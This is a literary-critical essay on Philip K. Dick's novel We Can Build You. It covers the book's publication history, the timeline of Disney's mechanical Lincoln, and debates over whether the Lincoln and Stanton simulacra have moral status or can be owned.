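# Philip K. Dick's We Can Build You and its Simulacra of Lincoln and Stanton

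## The story and how it reached print

*We Can Build You* is a science fiction novel by the American writer Philip K. Dick, who finished it by October 1962. It first appeared as a book in 1972. In the novel, a small firm that makes pianos and electronic organs builds working replicas of Abraham Lincoln and Edwin Stanton, Lincoln's Secretary of War. Dick calls these replicas simulacra, and they move, speak and reason as people suppose the originals did. Readers interested in artificial persons return to the book because the simulacra come across as more humane than the people who built them, and because one of them argues with a would-be buyer about how a man differs from a machine. Okapal (2023), in *Disentangling Human Nature from Moral Status*, calls it a key point of the novel that the simulacra seem better able to empathize than either their designer or the narrator.

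### The plot

The novel is set in 1982, twenty years after Dick wrote it. Louis Rosen, the narrator, is thirty-three and runs a business in Ontario, Oregon, with Maury Rock, whose original surname was Frauenzimmer. They sell spinets (small pianos) and electronic organs. Business is bad, and customers are switching to the mood organ, a competing instrument whose makers promise feelings instead of tunes.

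Maury proposes that the firm leave the music business and use simulacra to re-enact the Civil War at full scale, which he thinks Americans would pay to see. The firm starts with Stanton and then makes Lincoln. Rosen, the narrator, calls the two machines "the Stanton" and "the Lincoln". Maury's daughter Pris Frauenzimmer, who is eighteen and has just come out of a federal mental clinic, designs them, and an engineer at the firm builds them.

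The piano company cannot afford to build two armies, so the partners take the idea to Sam Barrows, a magnate who is selling land on the Moon. Barrows has no interest in the Civil War, but too few people want to emigrate, and he sees the simulacra as a way to fill the empty lots. He plans to trick settlers by moving in families of simulacra first, so that human buyers find what looks like a settled neighborhood. The Lincoln, however, has its own opinions about being sold.

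The book changes direction when Pris, who has long been fixated on Barrows, leaves her father's firm for him. Rosen, who has fallen in love with her against all sense, goes after her with the Lincoln as his adviser. The Daily Beast's *Nothing But Respect for My President* describes the result as a Cyrano de Bergerac story with a robot Lincoln as Cyrano, which is a fair description of the middle of the novel. Then a third simulacrum appears, a prototype of Lincoln's assassin John Wilkes Booth. Pris destroys it, and after that the machines mostly drop out of the story. Rosen begins to hallucinate that Pris is with him and enters a government clinic. He leaves it at the end of the book, by which time Pris is a patient again.

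Sandy Ferber's review in Fantasy Literature, *We Can Build You by Philip K. Dick*, complains that several threads peter out and that the main story of the simulacra is left unresolved. Nobody seems to dispute this, though it may not be a fault. The loose ends contributed a good deal to the book's trouble finding a publisher.

### A country that tests its citizens

Dick's 1982 America differs from that of 1962 in two ways that affect the rest of the book: the law requires people to take mental tests, and the Federal Bureau of Mental Health can commit those who fail. According to Okapal, a quarter of the population has a mental disorder. The disorders include a form of schizophrenia that flattens the emotions. The book's psychiatry belongs to its time, and what it calls "schizophrenia" is closer to a theory of coldness than to anything a doctor would now diagnose. Pris has already been through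 the system when the story opens, and Rosen goes through it before the story ends.

Readers differ about how sinister the arrangement is. pkcantexplain's blog essay *We Can Build You 1962* (2014) finds the bureau's national network of clinics more than a little totalitarian "but also weirdly good-hearted". Visagie's dissertation *Products of dystopia* treats the clinics as government overreach, which it blames, along with late-stage capitalism, for the social decay that the simulacra reflect. The plot gives some support to both readings. The clinics treat people and release them, but they also hold people who never asked for treatment, and Pris hardly seems cured.

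The other change is that bomb tests have left some people with deformities from birth, and their fellow citizens discriminate against them. Rosen's brother Chester, one of these people, has an upside-down face. Dick presents this as a plain family fact, in the same tone as the organ business, and a reader can easily take it for a grotesque joke. But it matters for the simulacra, because the characters argue over whether the Lincoln is a man in a country that already ranks people by law for their minds and by custom for their bodies, and where a machine that looks exactly like a president would be accepted on its looks while Chester would not.

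Rosen narrates in the first person, which is uncommon in Dick's science fiction, and Ferber notes that he becomes less reliable as the book goes on. He lives under compulsory testing and is on his way to failing, so he has reasons to slant his account of who is sane.

### The manuscript

The best evidence for the book's early history is a set of file cards at the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, Dick's agent. An online bibliography of his work gives their contents in its entry on *We Can Build You*. The agency received the manuscript on 4 October 1962 and sent it the same day to G. P. Putnam's Sons, the obvious buyer because it had just published Dick's *The Man in the High Castle*. Putnam's declined, and over four months so did Doubleday, Simon & Schuster, Ballantine and Crown.

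The title on the cards is "The First in Your Family". Auxiliary Memory's *We Can Build You by Philip K. Dick* (2022) gives it as "The First in Our Family", and other reference pages repeat this. "Your" is more likely to be correct, because it comes from the agency's own file and Ted White, the editor who eventually bought the novel, also remembered it that way.

White had worked at the agency in 1963. He heard about the unsold novel from someone there, then or later, and asked for it once he became editor of the magazine *Amazing Stories*. He ran it in two parts, in the November 1969 and January 1970 issues, as "A. Lincoln, Simulacrum". He chose that title himself and wrote a last chapter for it. In a letter reprinted in the bibliography's entry on *A. Lincoln, Simulacrum*, he says the book had gone unsold for ten years by then, though by the agency's dates it was seven.

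White also tried to find it a book publisher. He gave a copy to Terry Carr, an editor at Ace Books, who disliked it and passed it to his colleague Donald Wollheim. According to White, Wollheim had already rejected the original version and now rejected the new one too. The earlier rejection would bring the total before the serial to at least six. Wollheim then left to start his own imprint, DAW Books, and changed his mind. DAW published the novel in July 1972 as a 206-page paperback at 95 cents, under its third and final title and without White's chapter.

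Even the sale went badly, if Dick's account is right. He told two interviewers that DAW paid him late, that he and his wife were living on one can of soup a day, and that he wrote to Wollheim threatening to give up science fiction and sweep floors at Disneyland. He said Wollheim advised him to come to New York and go on welfare. Dick meant the story to make the interviewers laugh, and it did, so it is weak evidence of what happened.

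### A hybrid that nobody bought

Five publishers in a row rejected the novel, even though Dick had a new hardcover at Putnam's. White said this was because the story did not resolve. The bibliography's compiler admits that nobody really knows why, but offers two other explanations. *The Man in the High Castle* won the Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, only in 1963, so the agency was offering the next book a few months too early to benefit from it. Some of the publishers had also already rejected Dick's realist novels, and may have taken this book for another one.

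Dick had spent much of the late 1950s writing realist fiction that he could not sell, while he earned his living from science fiction. With this novel he was, in his own words, "trying to fuse my mainstream stuff with my science fiction stuff". Without the simulacra, it would be a realist novel about two Jewish businessmen in a small Oregon town, a failing product, a difficult daughter and an unwise love affair. The Lincoln is a new line of merchandise that comes from a partner with an idea and some debts, not from a government program or secret laboratory.

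In a September 1970 letter to Bruce Gillespie, an Australian editor who published criticism of his work, Dick said the one constant in his novels was the minor man, always busy with some little factory in the ruins. In "A. Lincoln, Simulacrum", he wrote, this man makes "corny electronic organs" and later humanlike robots that become "more of an irritation than a threat". That description fits the simulacra, which are awkward to own and give unwelcome advice but never menace anybody as robots in the magazines of the period usually did.

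The rejections ended Dick's plan. "My vision collapsed," he said later. "I was crushed." He thought he had misjudged himself and the market, and he went back to what he called a more primitive idea of his writing, giving up the books that might have followed.

Dick remembered the rejected book as *Martian Time-Slip*, his novel about a colony on Mars, but the agency never submitted that novel to Putnam's. The manuscript that went there after *The Man in the High Castle* was "The First in Your Family", so the disappointment he described was almost certainly over that book. He wrote *Martian Time-Slip* next, however, and the bibliography's compiler supposes that some of the same intentions went into it. If so, Dick gave up the hybrid less abruptly than he recalled. Either way, he lost hope of selling such books to the general hardcover houses.

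### Did Disneyland's Lincoln come first?

Citing Dick's biographer Lawrence Sutin, Ferber writes in a review that the novel was partly inspired by the centennial of the Civil War and by a simulation of Lincoln that Dick had recently seen at Disneyland. The park has a mechanical Lincoln that stands up and makes a speech.

But Dick told the same two interviewers that he wrote the novel "before Disney even proposed to build the Lincoln simulacrum". He remembered cutting the announcement out of a newspaper and pasting it on his study wall because he had already written his own book. He later went to Disneyland and saw the simulacrum.

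Dick is not a strong witness here. He mixed up which novel Putnam's had rejected, and White called this interview's account of the magazine publication "wholly erroneous". Dates are a better guide, and Disney's are well documented. *The Hall of Presidents Story*, from Disney's official fan club, D23, traces the Lincoln figure to a planned show with every American president on stage. Disney's design company, WED Enterprises, pitched the show to corporate sponsors in 1961, but they balked at the cost. A working president might persuade them, and by that summer WED had a Lincoln that could rise from its chair, but it was in the studio, out of public view. In April 1962 Robert Moses, who was running the upcoming New York World's Fair, visited the studio. The Walt Disney Family Museum's *Disneyland, The Classics* (2012) quotes Walt Disney's recollection that he introduced the two, Lincoln put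 out a hand, and Moses shook it and demanded the figure for his fair.

Dick's manuscript reached the agency six months after that handshake, and nothing about the finished show became public until later. *How Abe Found His Way To Illinois* (Anderson, 2014) traces the negotiations with the state of Illinois, which paid part of the bill. The legislature set up its fair commission early in 1963, the commission's temporary chairman saw the figure on 5 April, and the money was in place by the end of August. That month, Science Digest's *Preview of Disney's World's Fair Shows* (1963) included an item on "the living Lincoln". Disney, Moses and the governor of Illinois formally announced the show on 19 November 1963, the centenary of the Gettysburg Address. The Lincoln debuted publicly when the fair opened on 22 April 1964, and a version reached Disneyland on 18 July 1965.

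The account credited to Sutin cannot be right about Disneyland. Dick could not have seen a Lincoln there in 1962, because the park did not have one until almost three years later. It is also unlikely that he saw it later and worked it into the text, since White says the agency simply sent him the old unsold manuscript.

Dick's own claim, though, goes a little too far in the other direction, because Disney had been advertising a hall of presidents since the 1950s. D23 reproduces artwork from a 1956 press booklet for Liberty Street, the proposed park addition that was to contain the hall. Sampson (2006) reports in *The Liberty Street Story 1959* that publicity and signs at Disneyland promised an opening in 1959. The plan called for life-size figures of all the presidents, with George Washington as the lead. A Californian who read the papers could have come across it. No one has shown that Dick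 did, and a row of presidents in silhouette is very different from his novel, but Disney's idea of artificial presidents was public before he wrote.

The half of the story about the centennial is much more credible. The Civil War centennial began in 1961, when Dick was writing the novel or about to start, and Maury's business plan amounts to a centennial reenactment with simulacra as the actors.

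People understandably connect Disney's Lincoln with Dick's, since in both cases a company that could not afford its big historical show built one president as a sample and brought in a rich man to meet him. But the machines have little in common. Science Digest described Disney's figures as running off magnetic tape, with sound impulses opening valves and air from the valves moving the limbs. When the governor of Illinois came to the studio, Anderson reports, a technician operated Lincoln by hand while Walt Disney played a recorded speech. Dick's Lincoln has no tape, and it argues with Barrows when he tries to buy it.

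## How the simulacra are made and whether one can be owned

The makers of Dick's Lincoln also use tape, but it holds instructions, whereas Disney's held a speech. They collect what the historical record has on a man and feed it to a "ruling monad", which serves as the simulacrum's brain. According to Moody's notes *Philip K Dick's We Can Build You* (2009), the simulacra think and feel with these brains just as their predecessors did. Maury would like customers to believe this, and much of the book concerns whether it is true. The tapes also make it possible to build the same simulacrum again. Rosen, losing his temper with a psychiatrist, claims to be one of Pris's simulacra and says that she and Maury have the tapes to make another if anything happens to him.

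Three people make the simulacra. Maury has the idea and pays for it. Pris designs the machines; Moody credits her with the outer shells, while *Products of dystopia* treats her as the creative force behind the whole project. Bob Bundy does the electronics. In Dick's *Die Lincoln-Maschine* (2007), the German edition of the novel, Rosen explains that Bundy designed simulacrum circuits for the Federal Space Agency until it fired him. Maury hired him at the end of 1978 to build a mood organ, although he had no experience with organs. Bundy is dirty and unshaven, cannot look anyone in the eye and freezes when someone asks him a question. Rosen attributes this to a mild mental illness, but Bundy is good at his job, so the testing law does not affect him.

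That background makes the Stanton less of a breakthrough than it looks. The firm did not invent simulacra, although Visagie's dissertation describes their invention as potentially momentous. The government already sends simulacra to explore the Moon, and Rosen has always called them robots. Maury's new idea is to copy a particular person. The copy costs him $6,000, less than the price of four of the firm's electronic organs.

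Rosen first sees the Stanton in the back of Maury's old Jaguar, wrapped in newspaper. Maury pulls over at a roadside Italian restaurant, unwraps it and works some switches on its back. It immediately tells him to take his fingers off its body and pushes his hands away. They go in and order a pizza, and when the crust comes burnt at the edges, the Stanton shakes its fist at the owner.

### The father, the Stanton and Pascal

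Maury next tries the Stanton on Rosen's father, Jerome, to prove that nobody can tell it from a man, and Jerome can't. When the others explain what it is, he gets indignant on its behalf. He compares man to a reed, which almost anything can break, but calls him "a thinking reed" and finds his nobility in his knowledge that he will die. He says the Stanton is not a thing but *ein mensch*. Maury responds by reaching behind its ear, where the switches are now, though they were somewhere else in the earlier car scene. The Stanton goes rigid, the light leaves its eyes, and Rosen compares it to a shop-window dummy. Everyone turns solemn, but Maury soon recovers and remarks what a sales idea it is.

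The switch shows that the Stanton is a machine, which Jerome had refused to believe, but it proves less than Maury thinks. Jerome's argument was about thinking and about knowing that one will die. Being able to switch the Stanton off has no bearing on what it thinks or knows while it is on, just as Jerome can think even though an anaesthetic could make him unconscious.

Later Rosen asks the Stanton what it thinks of its situation. It replies that it is afraid when it considers its brief life, "swallowed up in the eternity before and behind it", and the small space it fills among spaces that know nothing of it.

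Both speeches come from the *Pensées*, the notes that the French mathematician and religious thinker Blaise Pascal left at his death in 1662. In one note, Pascal compares man to a reed and says he is nobler than the universe that crushes him, because he knows that he is dying and the universe knows nothing. In another, Pascal is frightened when he considers his own short life between two eternities. Dick gives the first passage to the father and the second to the machine, both almost word for word.

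The Stanton's quotation of Pascal does not show whether it is afraid. The machine may be reciting, either because somebody put Pascal on the tape or because Edwin Stanton had read him. But Jerome is reciting too, and nobody takes that to mean he is insincere. Readers trust Jerome because of everything else they know about people, so the borrowed words cannot distinguish the man from the machine. By Jerome's own standard the Stanton does rather well, since it talks about its life as something short that will end.

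Dick also gives Pascal's consolation to the man and his fright to the machine. In the frightened note, Pascal goes on to ask who put him in this place and time, and by whose order. Oddly, the Stanton has an answer, since Maury put it there for $6,000.

### The Lincoln wakes

The Stanton is bad-tempered and fully formed as soon as it is switched on, but the Lincoln takes longer. As it looks around the room, Rosen at first sees only perception in its black eyes, not emotion. Then he decides that he is seeing fear too great to count as an emotion, and he immediately works out a theory about it.

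Rosen thinks the Lincoln has just broken away from some "fusion" in which perhaps everyone once lay, a break that people made long ago. As he sees it, Pris, Maury and Bundy passed life on to the Lincoln rather than inventing it, having once caught it themselves like an infection. The Lincoln's face convinces him that life rests on dread, not on greed to exist or any other desire. This dread is strong enough to paralyse, and the Lincoln moves only because no creature could bear to stay in that state.

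The passage is wonderful, but Rosen's inference is weak. He finds absolute terror in a blank face, and he would probably have found it in almost any other. Maury, looking at the same face, says only that it sure looks at them funny. Visagie suggests that the Lincoln works as a blank canvas for Rosen's own anxieties. The novel gives this some support, since Rosen soon afterwards finds the Lincoln sitting at his father's desk, addresses it as "Mr President", and faints. The Lincoln may still feel something, but the only evidence for its dread is how Rosen, who is unwell, reads its expression.

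Rosen's claim about the makers matters more for ownership. If Pris and Bundy only handed life on, they are somewhat like the Lincoln's parents, and parents cannot sell their children. The critic Umberto Rossi finds the opposite view in the novel's title. In *The Twisted Worlds of Philip K. Dick* (2011), which Visagie quotes at length, he reads the title as something humans might tell simulacra: we can build you, so you are artifacts and products.

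### Barrows makes an offer

Sam Barrows, the one serious buyer, looks at the Lincoln and sees a "familiar mechanical man gimmick". The argument that follows goes like this:

1. The Lincoln has overheard Barrows talking of acquiring it. It asks how he could acquire it "or anyone else", when Pris has told it that there is now more impartiality between the races than ever before.
2. Barrows replies that this doesn't include mechanical men.
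3. The Lincoln asks him what an animal is. Barrows says that an animal has a biological heritage and makeup, while the Lincoln has "valves and wires and switches". Can a steam engine claim the protection of the Constitution? Has it the right to eat the bread it produces, "like a white man"?
4. The Lincoln answers that what matters is the soul. Machines can match men in everything they do, but they lack one.
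5. Barrows says that there is no soul.
6. In that case, the Lincoln concludes, nothing separates machines from animals, or animals from men.

This is a good trap, but it doesn't quite work, because the last step assumes that the soul is the only difference that counts. The Lincoln asserts this in step four, and Barrows never agrees to it. He has already named another difference, biology, and he can reject the soul and still rely on biology without contradicting himself.

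A biological criterion excludes the Lincoln, but it doesn't explain why nobody may buy Barrows, since cattle are biological too and people sell them. Barrows needs some other difference between men and cattle, and he has just rejected the traditional one, the soul. He could appeal to human descent, but strict biological definitions soon fail. Okapal tests one that requires a human being to have 46 chromosomes and to have been conceived through sexual intercourse, which excludes people with Down's syndrome and everyone conceived in a laboratory dish. The steam engine example doesn't help Barrows either. It shows that being a machine is not enough to earn rights, but it doesn't show that a machine can't have them.

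The Lincoln has a problem of its own, because in step four it says that machines have no souls. If Barrows had been devout, he could have agreed and replied that the Lincoln therefore has no soul, and it would have lost by its own rule. The argument works only on a buyer who doesn't believe in souls. Even then, it shows only that man and machine are alike. To conclude that Barrows can't buy it, the Lincoln also needs everyone to agree that men are not for sale, which it can safely assume in the America of 1982.

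### What Lincoln said at Ottawa

In the same scene, the Lincoln simulacrum makes a better argument by repeating part of Abraham Lincoln's speech of 21 August 1858 at Ottawa, Illinois, in the first of his debates with Senator Stephen Douglas over slavery. Lincoln was answering the charge that he wanted full racial equality. In the version that Okapal quotes from the novel, he concedes that a physical difference will probably keep the races from living together in perfect equality, and that the Black man is not his equal in color and perhaps not "in intellectual and moral endowments". But he says that the Black man is the equal of Lincoln, Douglas and every other man in the right to eat the bread that his own hand earns.

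The novel shortens Lincoln's speech at Ottawa. Between noting a physical difference between the races and claiming rights for Black people, Lincoln said that since there had to be a difference, he was in favor of his own race having the superior position. The simulacrum leaves that out, which makes it seem a little better than the man. What remains is still ugly, and a reader who expects a simple defense of equality should notice it.

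However, this concession makes the speech useful to a machine. Lincoln argued that a man can be someone's inferior in any number of ways and still have a right to what he earns. A simulacrum can make the same argument without denying its valves and wires or taking any view about souls. Barrows seems to see where the argument leads, because his crack about the steam engine is aimed at the right to earned bread.

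Okapal points out that replacing "Negro" with "android" and "white man" with a phrase for humans born in the usual way turns the speech into a case for giving simulacra moral standing. But the substitution preserves only the form of the argument. Lincoln was talking about people, and however low he rated their endowments, nobody at Ottawa could seriously doubt that they got hungry, whereas whether a simulacrum has anything like hunger is in dispute.

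Rossi judges Barrows more harshly, calling his reasoning "the traditional justification of racial discrimination (and slavery)", in which some humans can be bought because they are supposedly not fully human. Barrows's phrase "like a white man" makes this hard to deny, since he brings up race while explaining that the matter has nothing to do with it.

Rossi also thinks that Barrows is haggling when he dismisses the Lincoln as a gimmick, which turns the scene from philosophy to business. That seems right, and it makes Barrows's position stranger, because the seller's claim to own a simulacrum weakens as the simulacrum becomes more convincing. Barrows wants lunar settlers to take the simulacra for neighbors, so he needs a machine that can pass as a person and a law that treats it as property. Maury wants the same two things. He boasts that the Stanton simulacrum was as good as having Stanton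 alive in the room, and his original plan had made-to-order simulacra "blown to bits" for a paying crowd.

Moody compares the debate to "The Measure of a Man", the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode in which a hearing decides whether the android Data is property, and notes that Dick raised the question some 25 years earlier. A judge rules on it in the episode, but nobody does in the novel.

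### What is owed to the Lincoln

Okapal objects that people use the word "human" to answer several questions at once. He draws on the philosopher Benjamin Hale to separate four of them: how a thing came into existence, what it is, whether people must take it into account morally when they decide what to do, and, if so, how much it counts. The first two are questions of fact, and answering them doesn't settle the other two without a further moral premise.

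He also distinguishes moral agents from moral patients. People can praise or blame a moral agent for what it does. A moral patient is something that others can wrong, whether or not it is responsible for its own actions. A newborn baby is the standard example of a patient that is not an agent. A lump of concrete is neither, so it does nothing wrong if it falls on somebody, and anyone may smash it with a sledgehammer.

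The first question is easy to answer for the Lincoln, because Bundy assembled it. On the question of what it is, Okapal credits both simulacra with a capacity for empathy, which Dick considered the mark of the human. Barrows concludes from the Lincoln's wiring alone that it doesn't count morally, which is the mistake Okapal warns against. The Lincoln makes the same mistake in the other direction when it argues that man and machine are the same sort of thing and assumes the moral conclusion follows.

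Whether the Lincoln counts depends on which property matters. If it is reason, the debate alone is enough to qualify the Lincoln. If it is the ability to suffer, the evidence is thinner, consisting of Rosen's impression of dread and a speech from Pascal that the other machine delivers. Rosen does say that the Lincoln has "pain circuits", but he says it in the last chapter of *A. Lincoln, Simulacrum*. Ted White wrote that chapter, so it cannot settle what Dick had in mind.

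Okapal also argues that since it is wrong to buy and sell a moral patient as a slave, the dispute over buying the Lincoln must be about morality and not just about what kind of thing it is. The conclusion is fair, but being a moral patient isn't enough to rule out a sale, since a cow is a moral patient on most of the views he describes and people buy cows. To forbid the sale of the Lincoln outright, one also has to answer his last question, which is how much it counts morally.

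### Does the Lincoln act for itself?

Visagie, however, argues in the dissertation that the simulacra have little agency beyond what the historical men would have done, or what their programmers believe they would have done. They are "incapable of reaching beyond their namesakes" to a self of their own, and they matter for what they reveal about the people who use them. Visagie contrasts them with the androids of Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, who escape from servitude and fight to stay alive. The contrast holds, since neither simulacrum tries to run away, and The Daily Beast's *Nothing but Respect for My President Android Abe Lincoln* describes the Lincoln as calmly accepting its humdrum new life.

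The Stanton's trip to Seattle is awkward for this view. It meets Barrows there before he telephones the firm to say that he is interested. No record of Edwin Stanton covers visiting a man who sells lots on the Moon. Visagie could reply that Stanton would have done just that, finding the man with the money and dealing with him directly. But then nothing could fail the test, because somebody can always say that the original would have done whatever the machine does. The real Stanton also only ever did what Edwin Stanton would do, and nobody thinks he lacked agency for that reason.

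The details also count against a fairer version of the objection, that people change with experience while the simulacra only continue from where the tapes leave off. When the Lincoln challenges Barrows, it relies on something Pris told it about the present day, so it learns new facts and reasons from them. According to Moody, it discovers children's books, finds them fascinating and annoys everyone by reading them aloud. Both machines become advisers to the firm, and the Stanton is decisive about business, though its ultimate goals stay obscure.

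The Stanton pushes Maury's hands away before anyone has given it a reason to argue, which is better evidence of a will than the Lincoln's objection to being sold. According to the blurb for the 1994 Vintage edition of *We Can Build You*, someone like Lincoln "may not want to be sold". In the exchange with Barrows, though, the Lincoln asks how anyone could acquire it. This is a lawyer's question, and a machine might ask it without wanting anything.

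Visagie's argument about power is stronger. Maury can turn the Stanton off whenever it suits him, and it has no say in what the dissertation calls these "deaths". But this shows only that Maury controls the switch. Even if Visagie were right that neither machine is an agent, it would not follow that anyone may own them, because a newborn isn't an agent either. That conclusion also requires Visagie's further claim that the Lincoln is not sentient, which the dissertation mostly asserts and the novel never establishes.

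Okapal draws a lesson about method for robots and artificial intelligence, but gives no verdict on any machine. Finding that something has empathy, reason or a heartbeat settles no moral question until someone explains why that property should count. He thinks novels can help with the explanation, because critics who write about androids and animals are often building theories of moral status without calling them that. He expects the right answers to be hard to find, and to get harder as more complicated things come into the world.

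## Empathy in the machines and in their makers

In *We Can Build You*, Rosen meets the Stanton and soon afterwards Pris, who designed it, and he finds her less believable than the machine. Stories about artificial people usually make the builder warmer than the machine.

Pris is in a bathroom, cutting tiles for a mosaic, home from the clinic that had held her since her third year of high school. *Products of dystopia* quotes passages in which Rosen says her makeup leaves her "unreal and doll-like", lost behind a mask she has made of her own face, and decides that "she looked less normal than the Stanton". She becomes animated only when the conversation turns to the simulacrum, and the intensity in her eyes then startles and impresses him.

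Rosen keeps adding to the case against Pris. She worships Barrows and knows the routine he followed at twenty: up at five, stewed prunes, a two-mile run, a cold shower, then the law books. She owns a magazine with his picture on the cover, and to Rosen his eyes look like the dots in a snowman's face, with no emotion in them. He calls the pair birds of a feather, "or rather lizards of a scale". He also reports that Pris once cared about animals and then suddenly couldn't stand a dog or a cat. He is puzzled that such a person could make something almost likeable. He theorizes that she half knows about an "emptiness dead center" in herself and builds simulacra to make up for it.

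Meanwhile he comes to think more highly of the Stanton. After it tells him that it is afraid, he judges it more human than the people at the firm and thinks only his father has more dignity.

### Pris in her own words

After Rosen faints in front of the Lincoln and cuts his lip, Pris drives him to a doctor, and on the way she starts to break down. She says she will never touch the Lincoln again and has no further purpose in life. "I wish I were a man," she tells him, because women are cut off from so much. A woman, she says, can be a housewife, a clerk, a typist or a teacher.

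Later, in a bar, Rosen tells her that he is in love with her, or could be. She replies that she can't understand women who are always having children, though it must be nice to be "biological and earthy like that". She says that she is never happy unless she is doing things with her hands, and that the makers of the two simulacra empty themselves in giving them life.

The blurb for the 1994 Vintage edition of *We Can Build You* contrasts a machine that cares and suffers with a woman who "does neither". It is wrong about the woman, who is plainly suffering in the car. But when Rosen offers her love, she responds only with a remark about childbirth and handiwork. He thinks she builds because she is empty, whereas she says that building empties her, a feeling many people who have finished a long piece of work would recognize. None of the four jobs on her list involves inventing anything.

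None of this makes her kind. The online bibliography's entry on *We Can Build You* describes her as having almost no emotional equipment beyond a vicious repartee that keeps people away, and fewer feelings than the two simulacra. But someone who needs to keep people away may still have feelings.

### The Booth simulacrum

Pris's destruction of the John Wilkes Booth simulacrum is the hardest act to reconcile with Rosen's picture of her. Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, says she destroys it to save the Lincoln, and treats this motive as obvious ("of course"). Other motives are possible, such as anger or a maker's jealousy about her best work, but Barlow's explanation is the natural one because the simulacrum is a copy of the man who shot Abraham Lincoln.

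Pris swore in the car never to touch the Lincoln again, but in Barlow's reading she later comes to its defense. If that is right, she cared what happened to somebody, or at least to something. Yet Barlow also writes that she lacks all empathy and regards people as the equivalents of androids, and it's hard to hold both views. Barlow tries to reconcile them by saying that Pris's bond with the simulacra is stronger than any she has with humans, and that Rosen resents the simulacra for it. That may well be true, but it would mean that she can form attachments and forms them with machines. Rosen does much the same when he trusts the Lincoln. A stricter reader could say that Pris was only protecting her property, as a sculptor might throw herself in front of a statue.

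### Rosen in the library

After Pris leaves the firm, Rosen goes to a local library and reads obsessively about Abraham Lincoln. According to The Daily Beast, he is struck most by Lincoln's breakdown of 1841 and the letter in which Lincoln called himself "the most miserable man living" and said that he must either die or get better. Rosen concludes that "Lincoln was exactly like me" and that he might have been reading his own biography.

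The reading changes Rosen's idea of what is wrong with Pris. Distance alone can't be the fault, because Lincoln, Rosen thinks, "might have been remote, but he was not dead emotionally". The two differ in vulnerability. Lincoln knew the human soul with its lusts, its nobility and all its odd-shaped pieces, while Pris lives inside "an ironclad rigid schematic view, a blueprint, of mankind". Rosen adds, from his own experience of her, that the schizoid is not vulnerable. Dick used the psychiatric word "schizoid" for a detached person without warmth.

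This is a better test than friendliness, which is easy to fake, but Rosen applies it carelessly. The library books are about Lincoln himself, so they can't show whether the machine at the office is vulnerable. Rosen confuses the two when he says that he never caught in the simulacrum the "alienness" he caught in Pris. He also thinks of Pris as invulnerable, although he was sitting next to her when she said that she had no reason to go on.

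### Dick's theory of the android

Dick developed the contrast into a theory a decade after he wrote the novel. In *The Android and The Human*, a speech for a science fiction convention in Vancouver, Dick (1972) explained that he had usually given his artificial people sinister motives because he supposed that a decent machine would not need a disguise. He now thought the theme obsolete, because the machines were in many ways "actually human already". He imagined a man who shoots a robot and sees it bleed. The dying robot shoots back and sees smoke rise from the electric pump it had thought was the man's heart.

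Dick added that people could move in the other direction and become androids by becoming a means to someone else's ends, with or without knowing it. Such people are obedient and, above all, predictable. The android mind can't make exceptions, and it repeats a response long after the response has failed. Dick saw a parallel with the schizoid, who thinks his way through life instead of feeling it, and he quoted one who had told him in all seriousness that he received signals from others but couldn't generate any until he got recharged.

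In a second essay, "Man, Android and Machine" (1976), Dick wrote that humans and androids differ in behavior, not in essence, and used Pris as an example. He wrote that some androids are "absolutely born of a human womb" and even design androids, but lack warmth themselves. In his view, a human who only watches the fate of other living creatures is the same as an android built without feeling, and a machine acts human when it pauses in its programmed cycle because of a decision.

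The theory explains a good deal of the novel. It puts Pris and Barrows in the same class, as Rosen does, and it makes the Lincoln's wiring irrelevant. In a passage that Visagie quotes, Rossi similarly says that whether the characters are made of flesh or tubes is unimportant compared with what they do and strive to do.

But the 1972 speech's description of an android fits Pris badly in several ways. She is neither obedient nor predictable, since she walks out on her father's firm and wrecks a simulacrum. Dick ended the speech by blessing a girl who had filled her car with Coca-Cola from a parked truck, and Pris measures up fairly well by that standard. Rosen is closer to the speech's android because, after each failure, he goes back to pursuing a woman who doesn't want him.

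In the second essay, Dick defines an android as a thing "generated to deceive us in a cruel way" and expressly excludes any sincere attempt to make a human being in a laboratory. The Lincoln seems to be such an attempt, so it shouldn't count, but Dick calls it an android a few lines later. Pris is hardly a deceiver either, since Rosen notices her coldness as soon as he sees her. The cruel deception in the novel comes from a human, Barrows, in his plan for his lunar lots.

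The theory is weakest where it makes empathy the test of being human. Dick says that he and his audience mean the same thing by "android", "with the emphasis on the word 'thing'". By that test, a young woman who despairs is a thing because she fails to feel for others, and her own suffering doesn't count.

Okapal has a reply to this. Even if Dick is right that Pris is an android, she can still feel pain, so on the view that pain is what matters she is a moral patient, someone whom others can wrong. Calling her an android then describes how she treats people but doesn't determine how they may treat her. The reply works, but it reduces Dick's word to a severe judgment of character, which gives no one permission to do anything to her.

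Okapal also lists Rosen with Pris as a human who lacks the capacity for empathy, and the two simulacra as machines that have it. Barlow, by contrast, thinks Rosen's empathy allows him to recover. If two careful readers can disagree about whether the narrator has empathy, the test is harder to apply than Dick made it sound.

### Whose warmth is it?

Rosen narrates all of this, and he is obsessed with Pris and later becomes a patient in a government clinic. Rossi calls him a "partly-reliable, partly-unreliable narrator", and Visagie treats the Lincoln as a mirror for him throughout, not only when it wakes. Rosen is not a cautious observer. He reads a biography of Lincoln and announces that Lincoln was exactly like him, so the warmth he finds in the simulacrum could be his own.

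Some of the evidence withstands this objection. Rosen's father, who has no stake in the matter, took the Stanton for a man. Barrows badly wants the Lincoln to be a gimmick but still ends up arguing with it. Unless Rosen has invented whole conversations, the machines are intelligent. The evidence for their kindness is weaker. The Lincoln advises Rosen about Pris, but a good adviser can be patient without feeling anything, and Rosen is at that point very ready to be grateful. In the ending White added to *A. Lincoln, Simulacrum*, Rosen tells the Lincoln that it represents Pris's point of view about Lincoln. This suggests that its warmth may have come from her, though the idea is White's.

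Visagie's dissertation is inconsistent in not applying the same objection to Pris. It rejects Rosen's comparison as evidence that the Lincoln is human, but accepts it as "an indication of the inhumanity of characters like Pris". If obsession distorts Rosen's view of a machine, it should distort his view of the woman he is obsessed with even more. He told his psychiatrist that he considered it his sacred task to rub her out. Without his adjectives, the contrast between Pris and the Lincoln is much smaller, though it remains because Pris walks out on the people around her while the Lincoln stays to help.

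### A type of woman

In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) gives a reason to distrust Dick as well as Rosen. A bright, emotionally cold woman recurs in his fiction, and Hayles calls this figure the "schizoid android". She traces it partly to Dick's mother, Dorothy, whom he thought gifted and unloving and whom he blamed for the death of his twin sister, Jane, at six weeks. In his essay "The Evolution of a Vital Love", Dick described a series of slender, dark-haired women in his life and books, cruel at first and kinder later. Pris is the prototype of the cruel kind, and Dick described people like her as "not human and hence not real".

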